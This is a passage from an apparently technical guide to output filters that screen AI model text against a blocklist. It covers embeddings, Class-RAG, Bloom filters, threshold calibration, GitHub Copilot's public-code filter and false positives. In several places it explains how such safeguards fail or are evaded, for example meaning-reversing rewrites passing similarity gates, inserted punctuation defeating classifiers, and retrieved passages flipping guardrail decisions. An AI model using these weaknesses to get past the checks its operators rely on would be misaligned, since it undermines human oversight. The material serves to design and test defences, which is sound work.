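| Paraphrase | Combine flour and lukewarm water in the evening and leave them till morning. | Block |
| Safety warning | Never let flour and warm water stand overnight, because bacteria can grow in the mixture. | Allow |
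| News report | A bakery closed on Monday after customers fell ill from dough left standing overnight. | Allow |

Embeddings should place the paraphrase close to the listed instruction. But the warning and the news report are about the same subject, so they are likely to be close as well. The texts differ in what a reader can do with them. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which is about classifying prompts, draws a similar line between text about a sensitive topic, which is usually safe, and text that promotes or enables harm.

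The warning is particularly hard to distinguish from the stand-in passage. Adding "Never" to the passage barely lowered its edit similarity, and cosine similarity can be just as insensitive. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a safeguard that checked whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning and raised an alarm if its cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. The safeguard caught none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias tested. One of them replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The altered instructions scored between 0.83 and 1.00, and 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

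In a blocklist filter, the same weakness would cause false positives, because a warning can score as high as the instruction it warns against. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) similarly found that most general-purpose encoders did not score a paraphrase much higher than a negated version of the original sentence.

Some encoders do better. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, and the best two of nine set-ups scored the paraphrase higher 79–90% of the time. The test was small, with ten pairs of each kind per task.

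Training can also help encoders distinguish texts that share a topic but take different positions. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested how well encoders find arguments for or against a claim. With one strong encoder, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but supported the wrong side. Further training reduced this to 2% on similar data, but on another test set it raised the share of results on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. An operator could train an encoder in the same way to separate instructions from warnings, but would have to check that it still recognized the subject.

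In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) took posts that the social media platform Bluesky had labelled as breaking its rules and found the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to them. Human reviewers judged 34.6% of these to be unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. Similarity was a useful signal, but blocking on similarity alone would have been wrong about two times in three. The unsafe share would probably have been higher if the sample had included posts that Bluesky had already labelled.

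Harmless texts on sensitive subjects are the most likely to be wrongly flagged. In *Keep It CALM* (2026), a study of the encoders that image generators use, concepts such as combat sports and medical emergencies fell on the unsafe side of a boundary 27% of the time, far more often than ordinary concepts did.

### Using safe examples as contrast

A filter can avoid some of these mistakes by also comparing each output with a corpus of harmless texts. Suppose the news report about the bakery has a similarity of 0.84 to the listed instruction and 0.91 to another news report in that corpus. With a threshold of 0.80, a filter that uses only the blocklist would flag the bakery report, but one that also requires an output to be closer to the blocklist than to any harmless text would let it through.

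This works only if the safe examples cover the same subjects as the blocklist. Sentences about gardening wouldn't help separate a recipe from a warning about dough. The rule can also produce false negatives. If a model wrote the full recipe in the style of a news report, the closest match might be a harmless article.

*Class-RAG*, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, therefore uses similarity only to choose examples and leaves the decision to a language model. Its name comes from retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of giving a language model relevant documents along with a request. The system classifies a text in four steps:

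1. An encoder turns the text into an embedding.
2. Search software finds the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe examples in a library. It measures closeness by straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity.
3. The system puts the text and the four examples into a prompt, with each example's label and a short explanation of it.
4. A version of Llama 3 8B, an open language model, reads the prompt and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it gives to "unsafe" is the score.

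The researchers built the library from CoPro, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. They grouped similar prompts and kept the most central one in each group, which gave 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, wrote the explanations. They then trained the smaller model on 61,128 CoPro prompts, each with its four nearest examples.

To block a new kind of harmful text, an operator adds examples of it to the library. The change takes effect within minutes or hours, whereas retraining a classifier usually takes days or weeks.

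The library's labels can be wrong. *Class-RAG* gives an example in which "The surgeon's confident hand maneuvers the scalpel, conducting precise surgery" is labeled "safe", but a nearly identical sentence about a surgeon's "steady hand" is labeled "unsafe", supposedly because it might trigger self-harm. When examples this similar have opposite labels, they give the language model little useful guidance.

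### How well Class-RAG worked

The tests measured how well the system classified users' prompts, not models' outputs. The researchers compared *Class-RAG* with two classifiers that don't use retrieval: WPIE, a small model that Meta had trained for content moderation, and Llama 3 8B trained on the same prompts. They tested on CoPro and on two datasets that *Class-RAG* hadn't been trained on. I2P++ combines unsafe prompts with ordinary image captions, and Unsafe Diffusion contains prompts for image generators.

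The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The rows marked "average" combine the original text with eight altered versions, with changes such as typing errors, split words and look-alike characters.

| Test | WPIE | Llama 3 8B | Class-RAG | Class-RAG with added examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
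| CoPro, original text | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | not tested |
| CoPro, average | 0.840 | 0.908 | 0.938 | not tested |
| I2P++, original text | 0.361 | 0.165 | 0.229 | 0.791 |
| I2P++, average | 0.221 | 0.141 | 0.235 | 0.677 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, original text | 0.949 | 0.867 | 0.917 | 0.985 |
| Unsafe Diffusion, average | 0.880 | 0.803 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

Retrieval made no difference on the original CoPro text because Llama 3 8B already had a perfect score. It helped somewhat with altered text, but on a second CoPro test, with concepts missing from the training data, it raised the average only from 0.915 to 0.920. Normalizing the text first would probably help as well. Inserting punctuation into words cut the best I2P++ score from 0.791 to 0.318, and a filter can strip that punctuation out.

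The large gains came from adding 1,691 examples to the library. These examples and the test prompts came from separate portions of the same two datasets. The result is good evidence that an operator can quickly block more of a known kind of harmful text, but it provides little evidence about kinds that nobody has added yet.

A larger library helped more, but a small one gave more than half of the improvement. On I2P++, adding 212 examples raised the average score from 0.235 to 0.501, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677. Giving the language model eight examples at a time instead of four raised the score further, to 0.721.

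Irrelevant examples seem to be worse than none. *Class-RAG* averaged 0.303 on I2P++ with no examples in the prompt, compared with 0.235 with examples from the original library. It also scored higher without examples on Unsafe Diffusion (0.932 versus 0.914). An operator could leave out examples that are too far from the text.

The researchers also swapped all the library's labels to see how closely the model followed them. The model changed its answer to "unsafe" for more than 99% of the safe prompts it had classified correctly, but changed its answer to "safe" for only 12% of the unsafe prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. This suggests that operators can reliably block something by adding an unsafe example, but that adding a safe example may not be enough to correct a false positive.

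The test prompts were short, so one embedding could represent each of them. To filter outputs, the system would have to split long answers into chunks and give the language model enough of the surrounding text to recognize a warning or a news report.

### What later systems found

Later work supports the idea of updating a library instead of a model. *RAR* (2025) supplements an ordinary search database with documents that imitate harmful requests and rejects a user's query when the search retrieves enough of them, though its evaluation is preliminary. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) describes how TikTok uses a similar library in production, alongside its usual classifiers, as a quick fix for new harmful trends.

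In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) retested Class-RAG against CaseLaw, their own system for the social network Xiaohongshu. In CaseLaw, a language model extracts a post's riskiest phrases, main claim, topic and type of expression. The system embeds this summary and retrieves the 16 nearest past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts toward its label only if the post's similarity to it exceeds that threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer.

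On a five-category version of CoPro, CaseLaw averaged about 90% precision and recall, compared with 85% for Class-RAG and 82% for a fine-tuned model without retrieval. The extraction step made the biggest difference. When Lu and colleagues embedded the raw text instead of the extracted summary, recall for unsafe CoPro prompts fell from 88% to 66%. This fits the evidence that ordinary embeddings mostly capture topic, since the summary separates what a post claims from how it claims it.

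In another test, the researchers changed the moderation rules, which gave a fifth of the posts new labels. CaseLaw's precision and recall stayed at about 83%, while Class-RAG's fell from about 79% to 66%. CaseLaw's library received the new labels. If Class-RAG's library did too, its language model may have kept applying the old rules it had learned in training. Otherwise, the drop was mainly due to its outdated library.

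Majumdar and colleagues gave general-purpose models examples of posts that Bluesky had labelled. The models did best with typical examples of each category. When the examples were those most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too many harmless posts. The safe examples came from a separate collection of posts by verified organizations, so they may have offered little contrast in borderline cases.

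A written policy worked as well as examples. On random posts, the best model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples. The examples, many of which included images, made one open model about 6.5 times slower.

### Whether retrieved text makes judgments unstable

Adding harmless text to a classifier's prompt can change its decision. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested five language models as safety classifiers, with and without Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The passages changed 10.9% of decisions about harmful queries and 8.4% of decisions about models' answers to them. Most of the changes were for the worse (72% for queries, and 64% in a hand-checked sample of 150 decisions about answers).

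A single passage caused much of this effect, and randomly chosen passages caused it too. Telling the models to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed decisions but didn't solve the problem. With harmless queries, most of the changes were corrections from "unsafe" to "safe", so the encyclopedia text seems to have made everything look safer to the models.

Class-RAG may be less vulnerable because its examples are labeled and its language model was trained to use them. But it scores lower when given irrelevant examples, which suggests a similar weakness. An operator can test for this by classifying the same outputs several times with different retrieved examples and counting how often the decision changes.

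## Choosing a threshold

The right threshold for a filter depends on the blocklist, the model and the questions users ask, so copying one from another system is risky. An operator can instead score texts that people have already judged harmful or harmless, and see which of them each threshold would block.

### Calibration step by step

The procedure is the same for every kind of score:

1. Collect harmful test passages and a benign reference corpus, leaving out any text that went into building the filter.
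2. Run every text through the filter and record its score.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the recall and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags.
4. Plot recall against the false positive rate.
5. Decide what rate of wrongful blocks is tolerable, and read off the lowest threshold that stays within it.
6. Check that threshold on fresh texts, and repeat the test whenever the list or the model changes.

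The table shows invented results for a filter that scores each output by its longest match with the blocklist. The test used 200 harmful passages and 100,000 harmless answers.

| Threshold | Harmful passages flagged | Recall | Harmless answers flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 words | 190 | 95% | 4,000 | 4% |
| 8 words | 180 | 90% | 600 | 0.6% |
| 10 words | 164 | 82% | 90 | 0.09% |
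| 12 words | 150 | 75% | 20 | 0.02% |
| 16 words | 120 | 60% | 3 | 0.003% |

If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is ten words. Lowering it to eight would catch 16 more of the harmful passages but block another 510 harmless answers. A logarithmic scale for the false positive rate makes the plot easier to read, because on a linear scale the points for the last three rows would nearly overlap at the left edge.

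It is best to set the tolerable false-positive rate before seeing the results, because a slightly higher rate always increases recall somewhat and is easy to justify afterwards. The choice also depends on how much the service is used. At a million answers a day, a rate of 0.1% means about a thousand wrongful blocks.

Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a very large test. If a filter flags none of N harmless texts, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes at least 300,000 harmless texts. Small tests also leave recall uncertain. If a filter catches 90 of 100 test passages, its true recall could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

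Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has considered a similar trade-off for images. Its *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain online services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. For matching that tolerates small changes to an image, Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* call for "an appropriate balance between precision and recall". A company needs to measure both to know whether it has struck that balance.

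### What to test the filter on

The harmful test passages should not be copies of listed ones. An exact copy matches its original in full, so the filter would catch it at any threshold shorter than the passage. Testing with copies would confirm that the index works but would not help in choosing a threshold.

Harmful documents unrelated to those on the list are no better for choosing a threshold. A filter that compares wording would miss nearly all of them at any useful threshold, because they share no wording with the list. The most informative passages are related to listed documents but differ from them in the ways that real outputs do. They could include other editions of a listed manual, or answers in which a model gives the same instructions from memory.

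Testing on unlisted documents is still worthwhile, but the operator should report the result separately because it measures how much dangerous material the list covers. If the filter catches few of these documents, the list needs more documents. If it misses many altered versions of listed passages, the operator should lower the threshold or use a different method to score matches.

An operator may clean up the blocklist by removing every phrase that also occurs in a corpus of harmless text. Testing the filter on the same corpus would then produce almost no false positives, however many the filter produced in use, because the removed phrases can no longer match. The operator therefore has to keep part of the corpus out of the clean-up and use it only for testing.

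The harmless texts should also be as long as real answers, because a longer text has more chances to match. Testing on single sentences would make false matches look much rarer than they are. In the conversations that *ThoughtTrace* (2026) analysed, assistants' responses averaged roughly 480 to 810 tokens, depending on the turn.

A threshold that works well can become unsuitable when the list or the model changes. Adding documents to the list creates more coincidental matches, and a new model may write longer answers or use different stock phrases. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* advises companies that match images to adjust the amount of review regularly in light of the errors they observe. It makes sense to adjust text thresholds in the same way.

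### When harmful output is rare

When harmful output is rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its false positive rate is low. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 90 of the 100 harmful outputs in every million and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

In general, if h is the share of outputs that are harmful and f is the false positive rate,

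precision = (h × recall) ÷ (h × recall + (1 − h) × f)

With h at one in 10,000 and recall at 90%, the formula gives these results:

| False positive rate | Harmless outputs flagged per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

Improving recall hardly changes precision here. If the filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% caught all 100 harmful outputs, the share of flags that were correct would rise only from 8% to 9%.

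On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, the same filter would have a precision of 99.9%. An operator who knows only that figure would expect almost every flag to be right, but in use the filter would flag about eleven harmless answers for every harmful one. That many false flags may be acceptable if flagged answers only get a closer check, but they are much harder to defend if every flagged answer is blocked.

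### How lookup errors add up

A Bloom filter adds false positives of its own, because a lookup sometimes returns a hit for an unlisted n-gram.

A low error rate per lookup can still produce a high error rate per answer, since the filter looks up all L − n + 1 n-grams in a text of L tokens. If each lookup errs independently with probability p, the chance of at least one wrong hit is

1 − (1 − p)^(L − n + 1)

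MemFree was run with an error rate of 1% and n-grams of ten tokens. At those settings, a 50-token text contains 41 n-grams, so the chance of at least one wrong hit is about 34%. A response of 458 tokens, the average length in the speed test by Liu and colleagues, contains 449 n-grams, and the chance rises to about 99%. A filter that withheld an answer after a single hit would therefore block nearly every response of that length.

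Ippolito and colleagues saw hits accumulate in longer texts when they ran the reference answers of standard language tests through their Bloom filter. In one-sentence news summaries, 1.6% of the 10-grams gave a hit, and 18.5% of the summaries contained at least one. In abstracts of scientific papers, only 1.4% of the 10-grams gave a hit, but the abstracts were longer, and 86.8% contained at least one. Some hits were real matches, but the filter's 1% error rate probably accounts for most of them. MemFree can tolerate such errors because a false hit changes only one token instead of discarding the whole answer.

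The simplest remedy is to lower the Bloom filter's error rate. At one error in a billion lookups, the chance of a false hit in a 458-token response is about one in 2.2 million. For a blocklist of a hundred million n-grams, the lower rate increases the filter's size from 0.12 to 0.54 gigabytes, which the operator of a small blocklist can easily accommodate.

The other remedy is to require several adjacent hits. If the Bloom filter holds every overlapping 10-gram of a passage, a response that copies 12 consecutive tokens produces three consecutive hits. Wrong hits fall at random places, so they are seldom adjacent. The table shows the effect on a 458-token response at an error rate of 1%.

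| Adjacent hits required | Shortest copy that the filter can catch | Chance of a wrongful flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 tokens | 99% |
| 2 | 11 tokens | 4% |
| 3 | 12 tokens | 0.04% |
| 4 | 13 tokens | 0.0004% |

Each additional hit required makes wrongful flags about a hundred times rarer once the rate is low, and lengthens the shortest detectable copy by only one token. The increase in length is greater with the non-overlapping 50-character strings that Marone and Van Durme stored. Requiring two hits instead of one raises the minimum length for guaranteed detection from 99 characters to 149.

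The assumption of independent errors can fail because a Bloom filter always gives the same result for the same n-gram. If the filter wrongly matches a phrase that the model uses to open many of its answers, it will flag all of those answers. Testing on the model's own answers should reveal this, and the operator can then rebuild the filter with different hash functions.

Neither remedy stops the filter from correctly matching listed phrases that also appear in harmless answers. To prevent those matches, the operator has to clean up the list or raise the threshold.

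### What to set the threshold on

Each kind of score leads to different mistakes:

| Threshold on | Harmless text it may flag | Harmful text it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match length | Licence notices, long official names, famous quotations | Short instructions, and copies with a change every few words |
| Share of text matched | Very short answers made of common phrases | A copied passage inside a long answer |
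| Rarity of words | Names of chemicals, laws and institutions | Instructions in everyday words |
| Similarity of meaning | Warnings and news reports on the same subject | A dangerous passage surrounded by harmless text |

**Match length** is the easiest to explain to a user who disputes a block, and it doesn't change when other text surrounds the copied passage. The threshold can vary with the kind of document. Microsoft's *Protected material* describes a filter for copyrighted text that covers more than 200 characters of a news article, more than 11 words of a song's lyrics, and 40 or more characters of the stories and creative descriptions that accompany a recipe.

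Different limits for different kinds of text would make sense for a safety filter too, since one line of a technical procedure may be more dangerous than a page of propaganda. But Microsoft's limits follow copyright law, and its filter allows lists of ingredients and basic cooking instructions, so the flour recipe would pass. A safety filter would instead have to block the instructions and ignore the stories.

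**The share of text matched** takes account of several short matches at once. *What to Forget in Unlearning* (2026), which measures how much of a song or book occurs in a large corpus, defines it as follows:

coverage = words inside matching runs of at least N words ÷ all words in the text

"Mix the flour with hot water and let it stand overnight" differs from the stand-in passage by one word, leaving matching runs of four and six words. With a minimum run length of N = 5, only the six-word run counts, and the coverage is 6/11, or 55%. With N = 4, both runs count, and the coverage is 10/11, or 91%. The paper uses a minimum of five words because shorter runs often match by coincidence.

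Coverage falls when a model adds harmless text. If a 458-token answer contains a 50-token copy, the coverage is only 11%. Calculating coverage separately for each short stretch of the answer avoids this problem, but very short stretches can match common, harmless phrases, so a filter needs a minimum length as well as a minimum coverage. *DataComp-LM*, which removed repeated text from training data, warns that matching on 5-grams can delete a line such as "1 stick of butter" from a recipe because the same line occurs in many others.

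Marone and Van Durme tested a coverage threshold of 90% on passages from the Pile and paragraphs from newer news articles, and it separated the two groups without error. The test was easy because each text was either entirely in the Pile or entirely new, so many other thresholds would probably have worked too. Model outputs that mix copied and original text are harder to classify.

A filter could base its threshold on **rarity**, which OLMoTrace uses to rank matches. A match made of common words would then have to be longer to be flagged. The stand-in passage consists entirely of everyday words, so the filter could miss several words copied from it while flagging the name of an obscure but harmless chemical.

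Similarity scores can catch altered copies, but a threshold chosen for one score doesn't transfer to another. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) compared code written by ChatGPT with code under copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to use the same licence. The researchers found it hard to justify one exact cut-off, so they reported results at thresholds from 0.7 upwards in steps of 0.05. When they inspected individual cases, they found the vast majority above 0.7 suspicious, but only a few below it.

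A threshold of 0.7 would be useless for the safeguard that Frias audited, because even instructions with opposite meanings had cosine similarities of 0.83 or more. Replacing the encoder changes the scores, so the operator then has to recalibrate the threshold.

### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

GitHub Copilot, a widely used product, has a filter with a length threshold, though it compares suggestions with public code rather than harmful text. According to GitHub's *Preview*, the company introduced an option in June 2022 to block matching suggestions of 150 or more characters.

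In *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, Salva explains that Copilot removes all whitespace from a suggestion, then compares it with an index of the public code on GitHub.com. If it finds a match, it discards the suggestion and moves on to the next one. GitHub allows only 10 to 20 milliseconds for this check, although the index covers billions of files.

GitHub's descriptions differ on what counts towards the 150 characters. Salva refers to suggestions longer than 150 characters. GitHub's current documentation describes comparing suggestions together with "the surrounding code of about 150 characters", so a short suggestion could match if it completes a known passage that the user has already begun. A 2022 description that Ippolito and colleagues reproduce also mentions "near matches", but the later ones don't.

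Counting the surrounding text towards a match would be sensible in a safety filter. Suppose a user types "Mix the flour with warm" and the model adds "water and let it stand overnight". The model has written only six words of the stand-in passage, but the user now has all eleven. A filter with an eight-word threshold would catch this only if it also counted the words in the prompt.

GitHub updates the index every few months, so the filter can miss new code and match code that its owner has since deleted. Users who don't want blocking can see the sources of a match instead. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the coding agent, which works on programming tasks by itself, highlights matches in its logs but doesn't block them, even when the user has chosen blocking.

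GitHub says less than 1% of suggestions match public code, and Salva says about 1%. Matches are most common in new or nearly empty files, where the model has little context, and almost never occur in the middle of an existing program. A programmer who starts many small projects will see far more matches than average. An average match rate for a chatbot could be misleading in the same way, because chemistry students would probably trigger a weapons filter more often than other users.

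The figure counts all matches, including routine code that many people have written independently. GitHub gives the example of a line that appears word for word in thousands of files because it is the conventional way to start a program built with React, a popular toolkit for web pages. The line has only 62 characters without spaces, so it wouldn't reach the threshold by itself, but several such lines in a row would.

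### The research behind the cut-off

Before Copilot's public release, GitHub (2021) examined how often the tool repeated its training data. The study covered 453,780 Python code suggestions made to nearly 300 employees during their daily work. GitHub used software to search for suggestions that shared a sequence of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Each punctuation mark counted as a word, and the match could include code the user had already typed.

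This left 473 suggestions, or about 0.1%. Removing near-repeats reduced them to 185. A researcher sorted these by hand and set aside 144 that were repetitive strings, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or common ways of performing a task. GitHub called the remaining 41 "recitations", about one for every 11,000 suggestions.

All 41 recitations matched code found in at least ten files, and 35 matched code found in more than a hundred.

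GitHub estimated that about 17% of the suggestions the filter flagged were real recitations. That would be about 80 of the 473, so the figure presumably includes repeats. The other 390 or so amount to a false positive rate of just under 0.1%, close to the rate in the invented example of rare harmful output. As in that example, most flags are wrong even though the filter flags very few suggestions.

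The researcher chose 60 words by judgement, because some cutoff was needed and shorter sequences would rarely be very interesting. Most of the recitations were well above this threshold, which suggests that a somewhat higher one would have missed few of them. But nobody sorted the suggestions below the threshold, so the study estimates precision but not recall, and calibrating a threshold requires both.

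GitHub's descriptions of the filter also don't explain the change from 60 words to about 150 characters. The React line has 62 characters and, by GitHub's way of counting, 16 words. At that density, 150 characters would contain about 39 words, so the filter probably acts on shorter matches than the ones in the study. Its precision could therefore be lower than 17%.

GitHub's cut-off also serves a commercial purpose that a safety filter doesn't have. When GitHub made source references generally available, it noted that its promise to protect business customers against legal claims covers those who block matching suggestions. A copied fragment of a few words is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, so a fairly long threshold carries little legal risk. The same threshold could be too long for a safety filter, because a few words can be enough to make an instruction dangerous.

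GitHub's threshold of 150 characters is about 25 words of English prose. The stand-in passage has 57 characters, so a model could copy it exactly without triggering a filter with that threshold. The study also offers little evidence about rare documents, because the code Copilot recited was widespread, while a dangerous manual may exist in only a few copies.

GitHub's experience is more useful as evidence about running a filter. It shows that a service can check suggestions against a very large index in a few hundredths of a second, and that much of what a length threshold catches is likely to be standard wording. An operator who wants to improve on GitHub's method should also have people label a sample of outputs that fall just below the threshold, to find out what the filter is missing.

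## False positives and over-refusal

A GitHub researcher sorted Copilot's matches by hand and found that most were repetitive strings, standard lists and common ways of performing a task. A filter for harmful text will match such material too, and can also flag harmless discussion of a dangerous subject. The causes of false positives need to be considered separately because a remedy for one often does nothing for another.

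### Five causes

| Cause | Harmless output that the filter might flag | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup error | "Sing the song once more", which is nowhere on the list | Bloom filters and, rarely, hashed fingerprints |
| Stock phrase | "The results of this study suggest that" | N-grams, longest match, fingerprints, and edit distance with a low threshold |
| Name or title | "Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development" | The same methods, especially with a rarity score |
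| Ordinary passage in a harmful document | "Wash your hands before you begin", from page one of a listed recipe | Every method that indexes passages |
| Legitimate discussion | A warning about dough left out overnight | Embeddings, and methods that compare wording if the text quotes a listed passage |

When a filter flags a stock phrase, a name or an ordinary passage, it has correctly found the words in a listed document but wrongly treated them as dangerous. A more accurate index would not prevent these false positives, because it would find the same words. It could prevent only lookup errors, which are mistakes in the search itself and which a suffix array never makes.

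Ordinary passages in indexed text cause false positives with embeddings as well as with exact matching. If the operator indexes the hygiene tip along with the rest of the recipe, any paraphrase of the tip becomes a semantic match. TLSH, which reduces a whole file to one code, mostly avoids this problem because a single shared paragraph has little effect on the code of a long document.

Legitimate discussion is harder to deal with. The warning about dough really is similar to the recipe, and the recipe belongs on the list, so removing bad entries from the list won't prevent this false positive.

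### Hits on correct benchmark answers

Ippolito and colleagues ran the reference answers from standard language tests through MemFree's Bloom filter to estimate how often the filter could interfere with a correct answer. The filter contained common 10-grams from the Pile, not harmful text.

A hit means a model using MemFree couldn't produce that reference answer word for word. It could still give the same information in different words, so the figures are a worst case.

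The last column of the table is an estimate of how many hits came from the filter's 1% error rate. If a share t of the 10-grams is really in the index, and the filter wrongly reports 1% of the others, the hit rate is t + 0.01 × (1 − t). Solving for t gives the share of 10-grams that are real matches, and the rest of the hit rate is due to errors.

| Reference answers | Answers with at least one hit | 10-grams that gave a hit | Hits due to filter error |
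|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 86.8% | 1.38% | 72% |
| Summaries of US bills | 88.6% | 3.0% | 33% |
| Answers to SQuAD reading questions | 1.1% | 5.9% | 16% |

About seven in ten hits in the abstracts were therefore errors. The two percentages in that row are consistent with abstracts of about 146 10-grams each. At that length, errors alone would produce at least one hit in about 77% of abstracts. A filter without errors would find a real match in at most 43% of them, and in fewer if the matches tend to cluster in the same abstracts.

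The low figure for SQuAD is misleading because only 9.8% of the answers are long enough to contain a 10-gram, and about one in nine of those gave a hit. Most of the hits were real, and Ippolito and colleagues' examples include a list of scientists' names. Names also stand out among the hits in the summaries of bills, such as the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. In fact-based tests, a single name can take up ten tokens or more, and a model has no other way to write it.

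In another test, only 1.0% of the 10-grams in restaurant descriptions gave a hit, which is no more than the error rate, yet 88.9% of the descriptions contained at least one hit. The descriptions reuse a small stock of phrases, so a few false hits probably recurred in nearly all of them.

A larger Bloom filter would remove nearly all of the errors. Real matches should be much rarer with a blocklist, because it contains far fewer everyday phrases than 800 gigabytes of general text. These matches will be most common in answers about the same field as the listed documents. A list of chemistry papers, for example, will contain the names chemists use every day.

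### Differences between languages

The same test showed much higher hit rates in some other languages:

| Reference answers | Answers with at least one hit | 10-grams that gave a hit |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, English | 27.4% | 4.7% |
| WebNLG, Russian | 99.6% | 42.9% |
| News summaries, German | 58.7% | 2.58% |
| News summaries, Spanish | 42.3% | 2.2% |
| News summaries, English | 18.5% | 1.6% |

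WebNLG, a task in which software turns database entries into sentences, gives the clearest comparison because it exists in both English and Russian. The filter's errors account for almost none of the Russian hits. Ippolito and colleagues attribute the difference between the two languages to GPT-Neo's English-based vocabulary, which splits text in other languages into more tokens.

Ten tokens of English usually cover about seven words. The German 10-grams that matched included "zum neuen Vorsitzenden" ("as the new chairman"), which is three words, and "für verfassungswidrig" ("unconstitutional"), which is two. The filter was in effect matching two- and three-word phrases, which recur constantly. Russian uses a different alphabet, so its words break into even smaller pieces, and ten tokens may cover no more than two words.

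An operator who sets a threshold in tokens and tests it only in English could block Russian speakers many times more often than English speakers. Newer models' vocabularies cover more languages, which should narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it.

Counting words or characters instead of tokens removes the dependence on the tokenizer's vocabulary, but neither unit holds the same amount of content in every language. German compounds are single words, and 50 characters of Chinese contain much more information than 50 characters of English. The operator therefore needs a benign reference corpus and a separate threshold for each major language.

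### How often ordinary answers repeat existing text

People wrote or selected the benchmark answers. Models' own answers may repeat existing text more often, and *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more often. The study tested versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since replaced.

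The researchers wrote or collected 3,696 ordinary requests in 15 categories, such as travel blogs, tutorials, book reviews and recommendation letters. They compared the models' answers with 10 terabytes of web text, which stood in for the secret training data. They counted every stretch of at least 50 characters that appeared word for word in the web text, excluding anything the model could have copied from the prompt.

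Such stretches made up between 7% and 15% of each model's text. Encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%, and explanatory writing in general had three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing. Half of the short stories written for an online forum's prompts had none.

People repeat existing text much less than models do. For stories, explanations and film reviews, the researchers collected human texts written after the models' training data ended. The median share of text in 50-character matches was zero for people in all three categories and up to 7.5% for the models. Human film reviews averaged over 7%, mainly because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied other websites.

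An operator who measures false positives on human writing will underestimate them, so the benign reference corpus should include harmless answers from the model, with plenty of explanations and tutorials.

Many of the matches were clichés that anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", from Llama 3.1 8B. Others were distinctive enough to suggest memorization, and Aerni and colleagues found no clear line between the two kinds. Nearly every answer shared a 30-character string with the web, but only about 2.5% shared one of 100 characters and 0.01% shared one of 1,000.

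The researchers also told the models to avoid reproducing existing text, which cut the overlap from about 16% to 6% for the Llama models. An operator could use such an instruction to reduce the number of coincidental matches that reach the filter. The operator would still need the filter, because the models occasionally copied 600 to 700 characters even with the instruction.

Barmina and colleagues (2026) searched the models' own training data instead of a stand-in. For each model, they started with 1,000 everyday sentences and 1,000 sentences from sources that resembled its training data, then removed any that occurred in that data. The model wrote ten continuations of each remaining sentence, each up to 256 tokens long.

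The longest match in a continuation averaged 13 to 18 tokens, so a ten-token threshold on the same kind of index would flag a typical harmless output. At 50 tokens, 0.4 to 0.9% of outputs had a match when the prompt was an everyday sentence, and 1.4 to 2.8% did when it was close to the training data. A prompt can thus increase copying just because the model is familiar with its subject, which suggests that people who work in the fields the listed documents cover will see more matches than other users.

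The chance of a false positive rises further when a user keeps asking for new versions of a harmless answer. At least one of the ten continuations contained a 50-token match for 3.3–7.2% of the everyday sentences and 10.7–16.2% of the others.

Both studies searched very large collections of ordinary text, so their rates are much higher than a blocklist of a few thousand documents would produce. The studies are mainly useful for showing which requests are most likely to produce false positives and how quickly that likelihood falls as the threshold rises.

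### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

When a harmless question goes unanswered, the user usually can't tell whether the model declined or a filter withheld the answer. Over-refusal benchmarks test for both with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. An early one, XSTest, includes 250 handwritten prompts of this kind.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) built *OR-Bench*, a much larger set of 80,000 prompts. They had a language model write harmful requests in ten categories and turn each into five harmless ones. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. In a typical borderline request, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to watch out for.

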